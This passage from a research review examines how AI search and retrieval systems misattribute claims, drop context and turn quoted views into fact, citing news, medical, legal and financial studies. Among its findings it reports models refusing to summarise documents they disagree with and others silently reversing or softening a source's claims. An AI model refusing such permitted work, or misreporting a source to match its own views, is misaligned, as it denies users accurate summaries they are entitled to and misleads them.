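| Definition from the source | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |

The model's own explanation hurt almost as much as it helped. When a term's intended meaning is given only in the source, asking the model to define the term before answering cannot supply that meaning and may reinforce the usual one.

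Some of the gain from the other two texts could come from matching words, since the correct option often shared words with the explanation. Wu and Xiao looked separately at 180 questions where a simple check for shared words did not single out an option. Accuracy on these rose from 61.7% to 91.1% with the source definition and fell to 54.4% with the model's own explanation. Word matching therefore cannot account for most of the improvement.

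Definitions helped less in the main set of contract questions. They raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%, correcting 163 of its 320 errors but making 83 correct answers wrong. One reason is that a contract definition may depend on other parts of the document. In one case, the answer was in a redacted exhibit. Some questions were also faulty, and the model may have misapplied some definitions.

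Wu and Xiao also built a separate set of 671 contract questions around the definitions themselves. Adding the definition raised accuracy on this set from 77.2% to 98.2%, so a definition is very effective when it contains the answer, but a real clause may require further text. A model-written summary raised accuracy to only 90.3%, which is a reason for caution about indexing methods that add model-written context.

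### Figures without clear labels

Models can also misread a number when its context is missing. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about Indian mutual funds. One question was about net inflow, the money investors put in minus the money they took out. A lookup tool returned only the figure 84,955, in a field called "growth". This was the month's change in the funds' total assets, which also reflects market movements. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reported it as the net inflow, though it was nearly three times the true figure of 29,329 crore rupees (a crore is ten million).

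Three models answered 14 questions of this kind, each in three wordings, from an ambiguous record, and 96 of their 126 answers were wrong. When the tool returned all the candidate figures with clear labels, 7 were wrong. When the question was precise, the models put the user's label on the wrong figure in 26 of 42 answers with the ambiguous record and in none of the 42 with labelled records.

The labelled records had clearer names and also contained the figure the user wanted. To separate the two effects, Yadav and colleagues tested three small models with the original single figure under a more accurate name. When the figure belonged to a different company or fund, or came from a different method of calculation, wrongly labelled answers fell from 42 to 10 out of 54. When it measured something close to what the user had asked for, as in the inflow example, they fell only from 59 to 57 out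 of 72. Clear labels helped, but much of the improvement in the main test probably came from having the right figure.

Newer models varied widely. With the ambiguous records, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 99 wrong answers out of 126. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave 38, and more often pointed out the missing context or asked the user to clarify.

Models also filled gaps in what they knew about the user. Yadav and colleagues removed an investor's country of residence from the profile, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro how much the investor would receive from selling fund units. Tax is withheld from non-residents, but in all 20 runs the model gave the figure for a resident without mentioning the assumption. GPT-4.1 applied a tax rule that India had replaced in July 2024, after the model's training data ended. The researchers chose these two models because they had failed in earlier trials. When the missing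 fact was available through a tool, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked it up and answered correctly in all 20 runs. For these reasons, Yadav and colleagues present their results as evidence of how such errors arise and do not estimate how often they occur.

Checking answers against the data has the same weakness described earlier for citations. Yadav and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to judge 44 answers that mislabeled a figure. It caught 23 when given the question and the data, and 40 when also given a description of what each field measures. Even with these descriptions, it accepted 42 of 52 answers that relied on one reading of a vague question without saying so. Such answers do respond to the question as worded, so a judge would need an explicit instruction to require that they state the assumption.

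### Medical answers that are accurate but misleading

An answer can also mislead by what it leaves out, even when each of its sentences is accurate. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue this about health searches in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*. They tested Perplexity, an AI search engine, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. AI Overviews reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026).

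Wong and colleagues built 178 queries from templates. Some were about 13 diagnoses disputed in the medical literature, and gave either the condition's name alone or "symptoms of" followed by the name. The rest were about 28 medical procedures, such as breast biopsies. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of the labels.

| What the answers included | Google | Perplexity |
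|---|---|---|
| That the diagnosis is disputed, when the query was its name | 100% | 100% |
| That the diagnosis is disputed, when the query asked for symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| Any statistics, when the query asked about complications | 4% | 5% |
| Benefits of the procedure, when the query asked about complications | 6% | 10% |

The first two rows show that the systems could find the dispute but often left it out when the user wrote as if the condition were real.

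The wording of the question also affected which sources the systems cited. Wong and colleagues asked why each procedure is safe and why it is dangerous, then divided the number of web pages cited in both answers by the number cited in either. The average was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. Two lists of seven pages with two in common would score 0.17. An ordinary search engine would probably also return different pages for such different questions, but its users would see the pages themselves rather than a single confident summary.

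These figures measure omissions, but they do not show whether the retrieved passage lacked the missing fact or the model had it and left it out. Wong and colleagues report that the original sources did mention the controversies, so the information was lost either during retrieval or when the model wrote its answer.

They also give examples of answers that dropped a qualification. A search about whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer produced a cited statement that many patients choose one for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer returning. The answer left out the source's point that the operation is no better at preventing this than less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. Another answer described a "significant" increase where the source reported a change from 10.3% to 11.6%. The change was statistically significant but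 small, and a patient could easily take the word to mean large. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate their argument, so they don't show how often such omissions occur.

Wong and colleagues make the wider claim that patients come away with a different impression than they would get from the sources or a doctor. They argue that systems interpret questions too literally and treat documents as collections of separate facts. They want future systems to consider why a patient is asking, what the source was meant to convey and how the patient might act on the answer. Until then, they consider an ordinary search engine the better choice. Their claim about patients' impressions is a plausible interpretation of the omissions, but the query analysis did not measure what patients understood or did.

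Wong and colleagues also discuss the objection that a system should return what the user asked for, because someone who searches for complications may already know the benefits and unrequested information can be patronising. They reply that people tend to search in ways that confirm what they already believe, and that specialists have other tools. The objection is reasonable when the omitted information is a procedure's benefits, but much weaker for the other omissions. Patients who ask about complications usually need to know how common they are, and a list of symptoms for a disputed diagnosis does not correct the user's mistaken assumption.

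## How often do models credit a claim to the wrong person or document?

Measured rates of misattribution range from a few per cent to more than half, mainly because the tests count different things. Some count answers about news that have a faulty quotation or source, others count claims that no cited page supports, and one counts prompts that contain a fact about the wrong person, regardless of what the model then writes. A model can also misattribute a claim when it has the complete passage, so none of these rates measures the effect of lost context alone.

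### News answers checked by journalists

The broadest test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a BBC-led study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

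In the main results, journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" An issue was significant if it materially affected the quality that the journalist was rating.

| What the journalists checked | Answers with a significant issue | Range across broadcasters |
|---|---|---|
| Do the sources support the claims? | 31% | 14–51% |
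| Is the answer accurate, including its quotations? | 20% | 8–40% |
| Does it give a non-expert enough context? | 14% | 4–24% |
| Are direct quotations accurate? (1,053 answers with quotations) | 12% | 2–25% |
| Does it separate opinion from fact? | 6% | 1–17% |

The 31% for sourcing covers more than misattribution, because it includes answers that gave no link. Gemini also raises the figure heavily, with a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers, compared with 18% for the other three assistants combined. In 54% of its answers, Gemini used a phrase such as "according to Radio France" but linked to a different outlet or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4%. The broadcasters had begun each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have complied only in its wording. People who don't ask for a particular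 outlet might see fewer of these errors.

The figure for quotations is more relevant to misattribution, but it counts wrong speakers together with invented quotations and altered wording. In one answer, ChatGPT said President Zelensky had called the minerals deal "balanced and fair". The words came from Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, and the article ChatGPT cited names her.

Assistants also credited the views of people in a story to the broadcaster that reported them. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, and credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with an economist's remark that the AI revolution would not have happened without the chipmaker Nvidia. A system that stores a website's name with each passage, but not the speaker's, could easily produce this mistake. In another case, Perplexity found nothing on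 a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that he had not, according to the broadcaster.

The 6% for opinion and fact covers both attribution drift and opinions credited to the wrong person. The context figure covers omissions, some of which completely change a claim. For example, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 "analyzed" extreme weather events in 2024, or 11%. According to the source, researchers recorded 219 events but studied only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

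The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so only its own answers can be compared over time. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. Problems distinguishing opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, and missing context from 22% to 13%, while accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%. The assistants probably improved, but the two rounds differed in ways that could have favored either one. The first used paid versions of three assistants, which may have made its results better. The second used questions chosen further in advance, so it probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

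The EBU does not seem to have published a later round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a trade-press report from July, still gives the October 2025 figures. Those figures cover products from mid-2025, and all the judges were journalists whose employers have a stake in how AI companies use their work. Some broadcasters may also have judged more strictly than others, since the share of answers with any significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%.

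### Finding the article behind an excerpt

In an earlier test, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from articles without naming the sources. They took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They asked every tool for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. Columbia Journalism Review reported the test in March 2025 in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

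The task was easy for an ordinary search engine, because the researchers chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among the first three results. The AI tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined to answer, and the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones. Several tools invented links. Others cited a copy of the article on another site, which credits the text to the wrong document. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee a correct citation.

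Some of the publishers blocked the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages, so a tool may have had no access to the original article. That would explain why it failed to find the article, but not why it named another one. The test is now mainly of historical interest, since the tools included Grok-2 and a trial version of Grok-3, which newer models have replaced.

### One claim in nine in Google's AI Overviews

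A newer and much larger test checks whether the pages a system links to support its claims. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the text of the pages the overview cited. It classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported.

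| Type of failure | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| No cited page contains the claim | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS, a site that none of the pages mentions | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, though a cited page describes only a loop around it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagree | A film came out in 2024, though one page gives 2023 | 1.4% |

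The true rate of unsupported claims could be lower. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media and video sites, and many of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers downloaded them, so correct temperatures and forecasts counted as errors.

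However, the method probably misses many misattributions. A claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, and the typical overview cited eight pages, so a claim attached to the wrong page could still pass. The rules for splitting the text also excluded statements about a source itself, so a false "according to the BBC" would usually not be counted. Within these limits, the checking was reliable. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98, and the other two verdicts were too lenient.

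### Naming the author of a quotation

Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether 11 models could name the author of a quotation. In one condition, the prompt contained only the quotation, so the model had to rely on memory. In the other, the prompt also listed five quotations with their authors, always including the one being tested.

Models did poorly at naming a quotation's author from memory. When asked directly for the author, GPT-5.1 was right for 26.7% of 7,964 quotations. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did about as well, but at least six of the other models were right less than 10% of the time. The remaining answers were not all misattributions, because a model could also give no name.

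A second prompt asked for a short summary of the context in which the author wrote the quotation, without asking who the author was. The results allow a rough estimate of how often models volunteered a wrong name.

| Model, from memory | Right author | No author | Wrong author (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 13.0% | 57.8% | 29.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.4% | 34.4% | 49.2% |

When GPT-5.1 named an author, it was wrong about seven times in ten. Kimi-K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave the right author more often, but it also gave a wrong one far more often because it left the name out less. Ranking the two by accuracy alone would put Kimi-K2.5 first, even though it misattributed more.

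Models did much better when the prompt included the author's name. Given the same request for a summary, GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author for about 4% of the quotations, and GLM-5, another open model, for 1% to 2%. Llama-4 Maverick failed for 15% to 26%, depending on the authors' race and gender. These failures include answers that named no one, which Berman and colleagues do not consider necessarily wrong because the prompt did not ask for a name.

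This condition was also easier than most retrieval because the exact quotation appeared in the list with its author beside it, whereas a news passage may name the speaker two paragraphs earlier. But the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the lowest level, and the models might have done better with more of it.

Berman and colleagues matched authors by fame, using the number of Google results for each name, and still found that models credited white men most reliably. Working from memory, GPT-5.1 gave no author for 47% of quotations by white men and 64% of those by Black women. Across the 11 models, this gap averaged 15 percentage points. When the prompt included the author's name, the gap in failures to name the right author averaged 4 points. Search results only roughly indicate how often a model saw a particular quotation in training, so differences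 in exposure may explain part of the gap. Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, argue that misattribution in scholarship does the most harm to groups whose work is already cited too little.

### Facts about someone with the same name

A system can also retrieve a passage about the wrong person before the model starts writing. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, studied this in assistants that store facts from a user's past conversations. In their example, a user begins a message with "the standup with Alex is at", and the system might fetch the meeting time of a different Alex.

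Researchers put ten conversations from LoCoMo, a public test set, into a single store and asked questions about speakers who shared a first name. Of the resulting prompts, 54.3% contained a fact from a conversation involving another speaker with that name. A filter that kept only facts involving the person in the current conversation cut this to 30.1%. Their method for estimating which person a name refers to could not separate two people who were both stored as "john".

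These percentages measure how often a stray fact reaches the model. The answer may still be right, because the fact may have nothing to do with the question or the model may ignore it. In a separate test with outdated facts, Deng and Sinchaisri tracked some errors into the final text. Of 154 prompts that contained an old value, one small model repeated an old value in its answers to 45 (29%) and another in its answers to 67 (44%). The proportion could be quite different for facts about a namesake.

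Filtering by person can remove needed facts when the user asks about someone outside the conversation. In a set of invented messages, the filter removed every fact about a wrong person, but it retrieved only 2.0% of the facts needed about third parties. The estimation method worked better here because the store had separate entries for people with the same name. It reduced the share of prompts containing facts about a wrong person from 12.1% to 3.2% and still found 98.5% of the third-party facts.

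In 94 of the 145 prompts with a namesake's fact, the correct fact ranked first and the wrong one appeared further down, so checking only the top result would have missed it. The danger was greater when the store held no answer. For 60 such requests, every method without a rule for returning nothing supplied the requested kind of information about another person, such as someone else's meeting time.

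### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The same data can give very different rates depending on whether the unit is a claim or a whole answer. In the study by Xu and colleagues, 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of the overviews contained at least one such claim, because an overview makes about 13 claims on average. The EBU's 45% is a share of whole answers, so comparing it with the 11% does not show that assistants are four times worse than AI Overviews.

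The choice of text to check a claim against matters just as much. In two studies of health questions in AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues found that 5.2% of health claims were unsupported, while *Does the Citation Matter?* reports that 52.9% of the cited statements it could score were unsupported. One likely reason for the gap is that the second study compared each statement with the text cited for it, while the first accepted support from any page in the overview. The studies also used different judging programs and different samples, with only 74 overviews on trending searches in the first and 3,474 medical ones in the second.

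Both figures depend on how the researchers treated missing citations. The 52.9% excludes 4,996 factual statements in the medical overviews that had no citation. Counting them as failures would raise the rate to 67%. The EBU counted answers without links as failures, which is one reason Gemini's failure rate was high.

An average over all these studies would also combine facts that only entered a prompt, names that the model left out, and false quotations that reached the reader. Such an average would have no clear meaning, and it could change just because a researcher tested more products like Gemini.

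### Errors in retrieval, reading and links

The errors also arise at different stages, so they need different repairs.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The system fetches a passage about the wrong person or from the wrong document | A namesake's meeting time | Store who each fact concerns, and return nothing if there is no match |
| Reader | The prompt identifies the source, but the model names another or none | Llama-4 Maverick's failures with the author's name in the prompt | A better model, or a check of names against the passage |
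| Link | The claim may be right, but the address is invented or leads elsewhere | Gemini credits a claim to the Canadian broadcaster CBC and links to NPR | Take addresses from the search results and test them |

Faulty links can harm a publisher even when nobody believes the claim. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK found invented web addresses that appeared to belong to its site. It worried that readers who followed them would think it had deleted an article on a sensitive subject without explanation.

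Deng and Sinchaisri examined the prompts, so they could identify retrieval errors directly. Berman and colleagues put the right name in the prompt, so the failures in that condition came from the model reading it. The EBU's journalists and Xu and colleagues compared finished answers with web pages, so they could not tell whether retrieval or the model caused a wrong name.

The misattributed quotation about the minerals deal, for example, has two possible explanations. If ChatGPT received the part of the article that names Svyrydenko, it misread the passage. If it received only the words "balanced and fair" and some text about the deal, the system had already removed her name, and Ukraine's president was an obvious guess. The broadcasters saved the answers and their links, but we would need the text the model received to tell which explanation is right.

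## How often do models present a quoted view as the author's own, or as fact?

Researchers have seen several kinds of system restate someone's claim as plain fact (attribution drift), but they have seldom counted this error separately. For example, the EBU's 6% figure for confusing opinion with fact includes other errors. Smaller studies of news and court documents show more clearly how drift happens.

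### Three statements in one quotation

Someone who reads the minister's words about the invented Selwick dam could come away with any of three statements:

- **Report:** the newspaper reports that the minister said the dam cannot fail.
- **Endorsement:** the newspaper itself holds that the dam cannot fail.
- **Fact:** the dam cannot fail.

The article supports only the conclusion that the minister made the claim about the dam. A reader needs some sign that the newspaper agrees with the minister before concluding that it endorses the claim. Concluding that the claim is true requires evidence about the dam, or a good reason to trust whoever vouches for the claim.

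Reporting verbs often show what a writer thinks of a claim. "Said" and "replied" are neutral, "claimed" suggests doubt, and "proved" or "pointed out" implies that the writer accepts the claim. Quotation marks show that the words are someone else's, but not whether the writer agrees with them.

Jo, Visser and colleagues (2020) explain why dropping the speaker can seem reasonable in *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation*, a study of the 2016 US presidential debates and online comments about them. In an argument, they write, reported speech usually contributes mainly its content, and the speaker is there to support it. Their example is "Environmental scientists proved that vegan diets reduce meat production by 73%." The writer's point is the effect of the diets, so a summary that left out the scientists would keep the point but lose some of its support.

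The same construction can introduce a view the writer is about to attack. Jo and colleagues give the example of a speaker who tells an opponent, "You say that you want attention," and then accuses the opponent of not wanting it. Writers also sometimes distort an opponent's words or select the weakest part of them, so even the report can be wrong.

In the dam article, almost everything that separates the three statements is outside the quoted words.

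| Cue in the article | What it shows | Is it in the chunk with the quotation? |
|---|---|---|
| "Marsh replied" | The minister is speaking, not the newspaper | No |
| Quotation marks | The words are someone else's | Only if the cut falls outside them |
| "Two engineers … disagree" | Others dispute the claim | No |
| The inquiry's report of cracks | There is evidence against the claim | No |

Without these cues, "The dam cannot fail" looks like the document author's own claim. A system that split the article after every full stop would keep "Marsh replied" with the first quoted sentence but separate it from the second, so the minister's prediction that the dam will stand for sixty more years would look like the newspaper's.

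### Drift in a reporter's research tools

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three tools on document searches a journalist might do. They collected 300 documents about the U.S. attempt to ban TikTok: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. Their five questions ranged from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a request for specific testimony, with page numbers, from one court case. They gave the tools 10, 100 or all 300 documents, but ChatGPT accepted no more than 100.

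One of the researchers then checked every sentence of the answers. Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination, which here means a plausible statement that the documents do not support.

| Tool, tested in July or August 2025 | How it used the documents | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | Retrieved passages | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Took in every document in full | 40% |
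| NotebookLM | Retrieved passages and cited them | 13% |

The errors were mainly misattributed views and descriptions of a document that its text did not justify, such as "written for a general audience". Wrong names or figures were rare. Some answers presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as an undisputed statement about the dangers of TikTok, or concerns quoted in a news article as the tool's own assertions. Others used phrases such as "is seen as" without saying who held the view.

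Hagar and colleagues found drift in all three tools, including Gemini, which had every document in full. Gemini left out some speakers' names even though they were in its input, so cutting documents into chunks cannot be the only cause of drift. With all 300 documents, its prompt was about 923,000 tokens long. A model may lose track of speakers more easily in a prompt that long than in a single article, but this test did not examine that.

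NotebookLM had the lowest error rate even though it worked from retrieved passages. Hagar and colleagues think its citations helped. That is plausible, but the tools differed in other ways too, and with only 40 answers the gap could be due to chance.

Hagar and colleagues give no rate for drift. They sorted errors with an existing classification that had no category for drift, so almost all of the errors ended up under "miscellaneous". Because they tested one topic and had one person check the answers, they present their results as a guide to the kinds of error to expect, not as precise rates.

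Their paper is also inconsistent about how many answers came from each tool. The methods section gives 10 for ChatGPT and 15 for Gemini, and the results section gives the reverse. The methods section is probably right, because ChatGPT's upload limit ruled out one of the three document sets. The error counts also support it. Five errors made up 14% of the total, which implies about 36 errors. Faulty answers contained an average of 4 errors for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. If six of Gemini's answers and four of ChatGPT's were faulty, the total across the three tools is 36. If those numbers were reversed, it would be only 31. The 40% rates are the same either way, but if the methods section is right, Gemini made about two-thirds of all the errors.

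### A litigant's argument becomes the court's ruling

Court opinions contain many views that aren't the court's own. A judge may describe a party's argument or a lower court's decision, often at length, before rejecting it. Confusing whose view is whose matters more in law than in most fields, because a reading of a statute generally becomes law when a court with the necessary authority endorses it, but not when a litigant argues for it.

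In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) report results that are now mainly of historical interest but include clear examples of this confusion. Between March and May 2024, they put 202 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant American suppliers. Both companies had said that retrieval would largely prevent hallucinations. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third. GPT-4 without retrieval did worse than all of them.

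In several of the published examples, the tool presented a view that the court had only described, or had described in order to reject.

| What the tool wrote | Where the view came from | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| A court recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the game *Second Life* (Westlaw) | An announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game | Described the announcement |
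| A case recognised a federal statute as unconstitutional (Westlaw) | The defendant's argument | Rejected it |
| Alaska's supreme court noted that patients should not recover for purely emotional harm from a misdiagnosis (Westlaw) | The trial court's ruling | Reversed it |
| Sleeping on state land without permission is a crime in Missouri (Lexis+ AI) | A state law described in the opinion | Struck the law down |

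A chunk without its surroundings could produce any of these errors, but Magesh and colleagues conclude that in the *Second Life* case the model misread text it had. The passage the tool cited says "Linden announced that it would recognize" the players' rights, and Linden is the defendant. For other errors, they could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not exactly which extracts had reached the model. When one answer to a bankruptcy question discussed tax court deadlines, for example, they could not tell whether the extract lacked the key information or the model ignored it.

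The researchers sorted the hallucinated answers by likely cause, and an answer could have more than one. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and poor retrieval to 20%. For Lexis+ AI, the figures were 28% and 47%. The researchers did not count how many answers confused a litigant with the court.

A newer test doesn't fill that gap. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight combinations of retriever and model on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code. Between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, depending on the system and the legal text. Statutes and regulations don't set out one party's argument before rejecting it, so these questions give a model little chance to mistake a litigant's argument for the court's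 view.

Lawyers still rely on such tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a US federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Some of these involve invented cases rather than drift, so the total does not measure how common drift is.

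### What a legal source can support

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a stricter way to judge legal answers. They ask whether a source gives the system a warrant, or sufficient legal basis, for a claim. The test applies to a claim c, an authority a such as a case or statute, and a context k that includes the place, the date and the stage of the proceedings. The authority warrants the claim only if all of these conditions hold:

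- a exists
- a supports c
- a applies in the context k
- a is current on the date in question
- a has the legal status that the answer gives it.

Suppose someone loses a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A system could answer yes and cite a real, relevant rule that gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases. That answer would be wrong, because another part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

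The condition on legal status is the most relevant to quoted views. Taranukhin and Shwartz list several kinds of text that a system may wrongly present as binding law, including a judge's dissent and dicta (remarks not needed to decide the case). A litigant's argument presented as a ruling would fail this condition for a similar reason. The same opinion could still support a narrower claim, such as "The defendant argued that the statute is unconstitutional." A good test should therefore reward a system for keeping the attribution, which checking only that a citation is real and relevant cannot do.

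The proposal has little evidence so far. The pilot used six prompts and 18 answers that the researchers wrote by hand, so it shows how people could apply the labels but not how often deployed systems would fail. The full method would also be expensive because it needs legally trained reviewers; Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that automated judges can make the same mistakes as the systems they assess.

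### Mentioning a claim without making it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "The vaccine is a gene therapy" uses the words to make a claim, while someone who writes "The claim that the vaccine is a gene therapy is inaccurate" only mentions that claim. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could tell the two apart, using hateful or false posts paired with replies that rebutted them.

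GPT-4, the best model tested on this task, treated a quoted claim as the writer's own in 20.0% of replies to hate speech and 23.4% of replies to misinformation. It made the opposite mistake, treating the writer's own claim as a quoted one, in only about 4% of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, seldom made the first mistake but made the second in half of the misinformation posts.

These errors carried over to content moderation. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether a text was misinformation, it wrongly flagged 10.2% of the replies, including 25.0% of those with quotation marks and 9.8% of those without. The marks may not have caused the difference, because people tend to quote word for word when the language is more extreme. Still, they did not reliably stop GPT-4 from flagging a writer who was quoting a claim to rebut it. GPT-4 made fewer errors on replies with strong words such as "lies"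 or "fake", so subtle disagreement is probably the easiest to miss.

GPT-4 made fewer of these errors when Gligorić and colleagues added a definition of the distinction and worked examples to the prompt and told it to reason step by step. Wrongly flagged replies fell to 4.2% for misinformation and from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech, while the share of harmful posts that the model caught fell by about 2 percentage points. The models are now old, and the task was classification rather than answering questions. But each reply contained its own rebuttal, so the errors are further evidence that a model can misread a text even when it has the necessary cue.

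Models do respond to how a claim is framed. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 false statements, such as "The capital of France is London", and put each into 19 kinds of wording. They compared open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, using only facts that a model had answered correctly beforehand. After each statement they asked two yes-or-no questions, one about the false answer and one about the true one. Their measure was the context-following rate:

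CFR = C / (C + M)

C is the number of cases in which the model adopted the false claim on both questions, and M is the number in which it stuck to what it had learned.

Reports of belief, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London", and weak statements with words such as "might" ranked significantly lower than they would in a random ordering of the wordings. Appeals to authority ranked higher. These results suggest that stripping "my brother believes" from a claim could make a model more likely to accept it. They do not isolate the effect of the reporting verb, because the reports of belief cited a brother or a neighbour, whereas the appeals to authority cited a reference work or institution. The statements were also single sentences from templates, with no surrounding document.

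Models can also make the opposite error and present a claim the author endorses as one the author merely reports. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise complete documents, averaging 264 words, that each presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents came in 940 pairs that differed only in whether the claim agreed with what models generally believe. When models summarised claims they reject, some summaries still reported the claim but removed the document's endorsement by changing "confirmed" to "claims" or "alleges". Others reversed the claim without telling the reader.

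Zahraei and colleagues counted a summary as faithful if it stated the source's claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. Every model was less faithful when it disagreed with the source, by 4 to 32 percentage points. The largest gap was for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was faithful to 99% of the documents it agreed with and 67% of those it disagreed with. The remaining 33% were not necessarily misreported, because refusals also counted as unfaithful. On safety-related and social topics, it refused to summarize 47% of the documents it disagreed with and silently reversed the claim in about 1%. A version of the open model Tulu-3 reversed the claim in 47% of such documents.

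An older test, *Belief in the Machine* (2024), found a related confusion between belief and fact. When asked about false beliefs, models were right about 81% of the time if the belief was that of a third person, such as "James", but only 54% of the time if it was the user's own. They tended to check the fact even when the task was only to acknowledge the belief. An answer's wording can therefore reflect what the model treats as true as well as what the source says, so missing context is only one reason an answer might add or drop a word like "says" or "claims".

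### Does removing the speaker cause drift?

An experiment could measure this by giving a model the same passage with and without "Marsh replied" and counting how often each version leads the model to state the claim as fact. No published study appears to have done this with retrieved passages. Several studies have changed only the speaker of a claim, but they measured whether models accepted or approved of the claim, not whether models attributed it to its speaker.

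*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) came closest to measuring this. Six small open models answered multiple-choice questions, saw six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, and then answered again. The table shows how often the models changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Text inserted between the two answers | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check, with no answer suggested | 10.3% |
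| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| "Person 1: The answer is B", and so on | 57.4% |
| Named people, such as "Alice: I'm fairly sure it's B" | 66.8% |

Most of the effect occurred even without a speaker. Removing the bare label "Person 1" raised the error rate by 9 points, which is consistent with unattributed claims seeming more like facts. But the error rate was almost the same with named people as with no speaker. The versions with named people also used more conversational wording, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the speaker. Labeling the speaker an expert raised the error rate, which is an effect of authority.

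Tests that ask models to rate a text have found only small effects from changing its stated author. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) compared prompts that differed only in the line naming an answer's author. On average, models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt said they had written it than when it named another model. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) included a version with no author. Some models agreed slightly less with a text when the prompt attributed it to "a person" than when it named no author, while OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) is closer to reported speech because its prompts name a speaker and then quote a claim, but it compares one speaker with another and has no version without a speaker.

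The effect of cutting on drift would be the difference between two rates for the same passages:

effect of cutting = P(drift | speaker removed) − P(drift | speaker kept)

The errors that Hagar and colleagues found in Gemini's answers suggest that the second rate is above zero. The first is probably higher, since a model that receives only the minister's words cannot name her. It could still avoid drift by writing "According to one source" or looking up the rest of the article. Nobody has measured both rates on the same passages, so the share of drift that cutting causes is unknown.

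## How readily do models accept what was retrieved, and do they weigh who said it?

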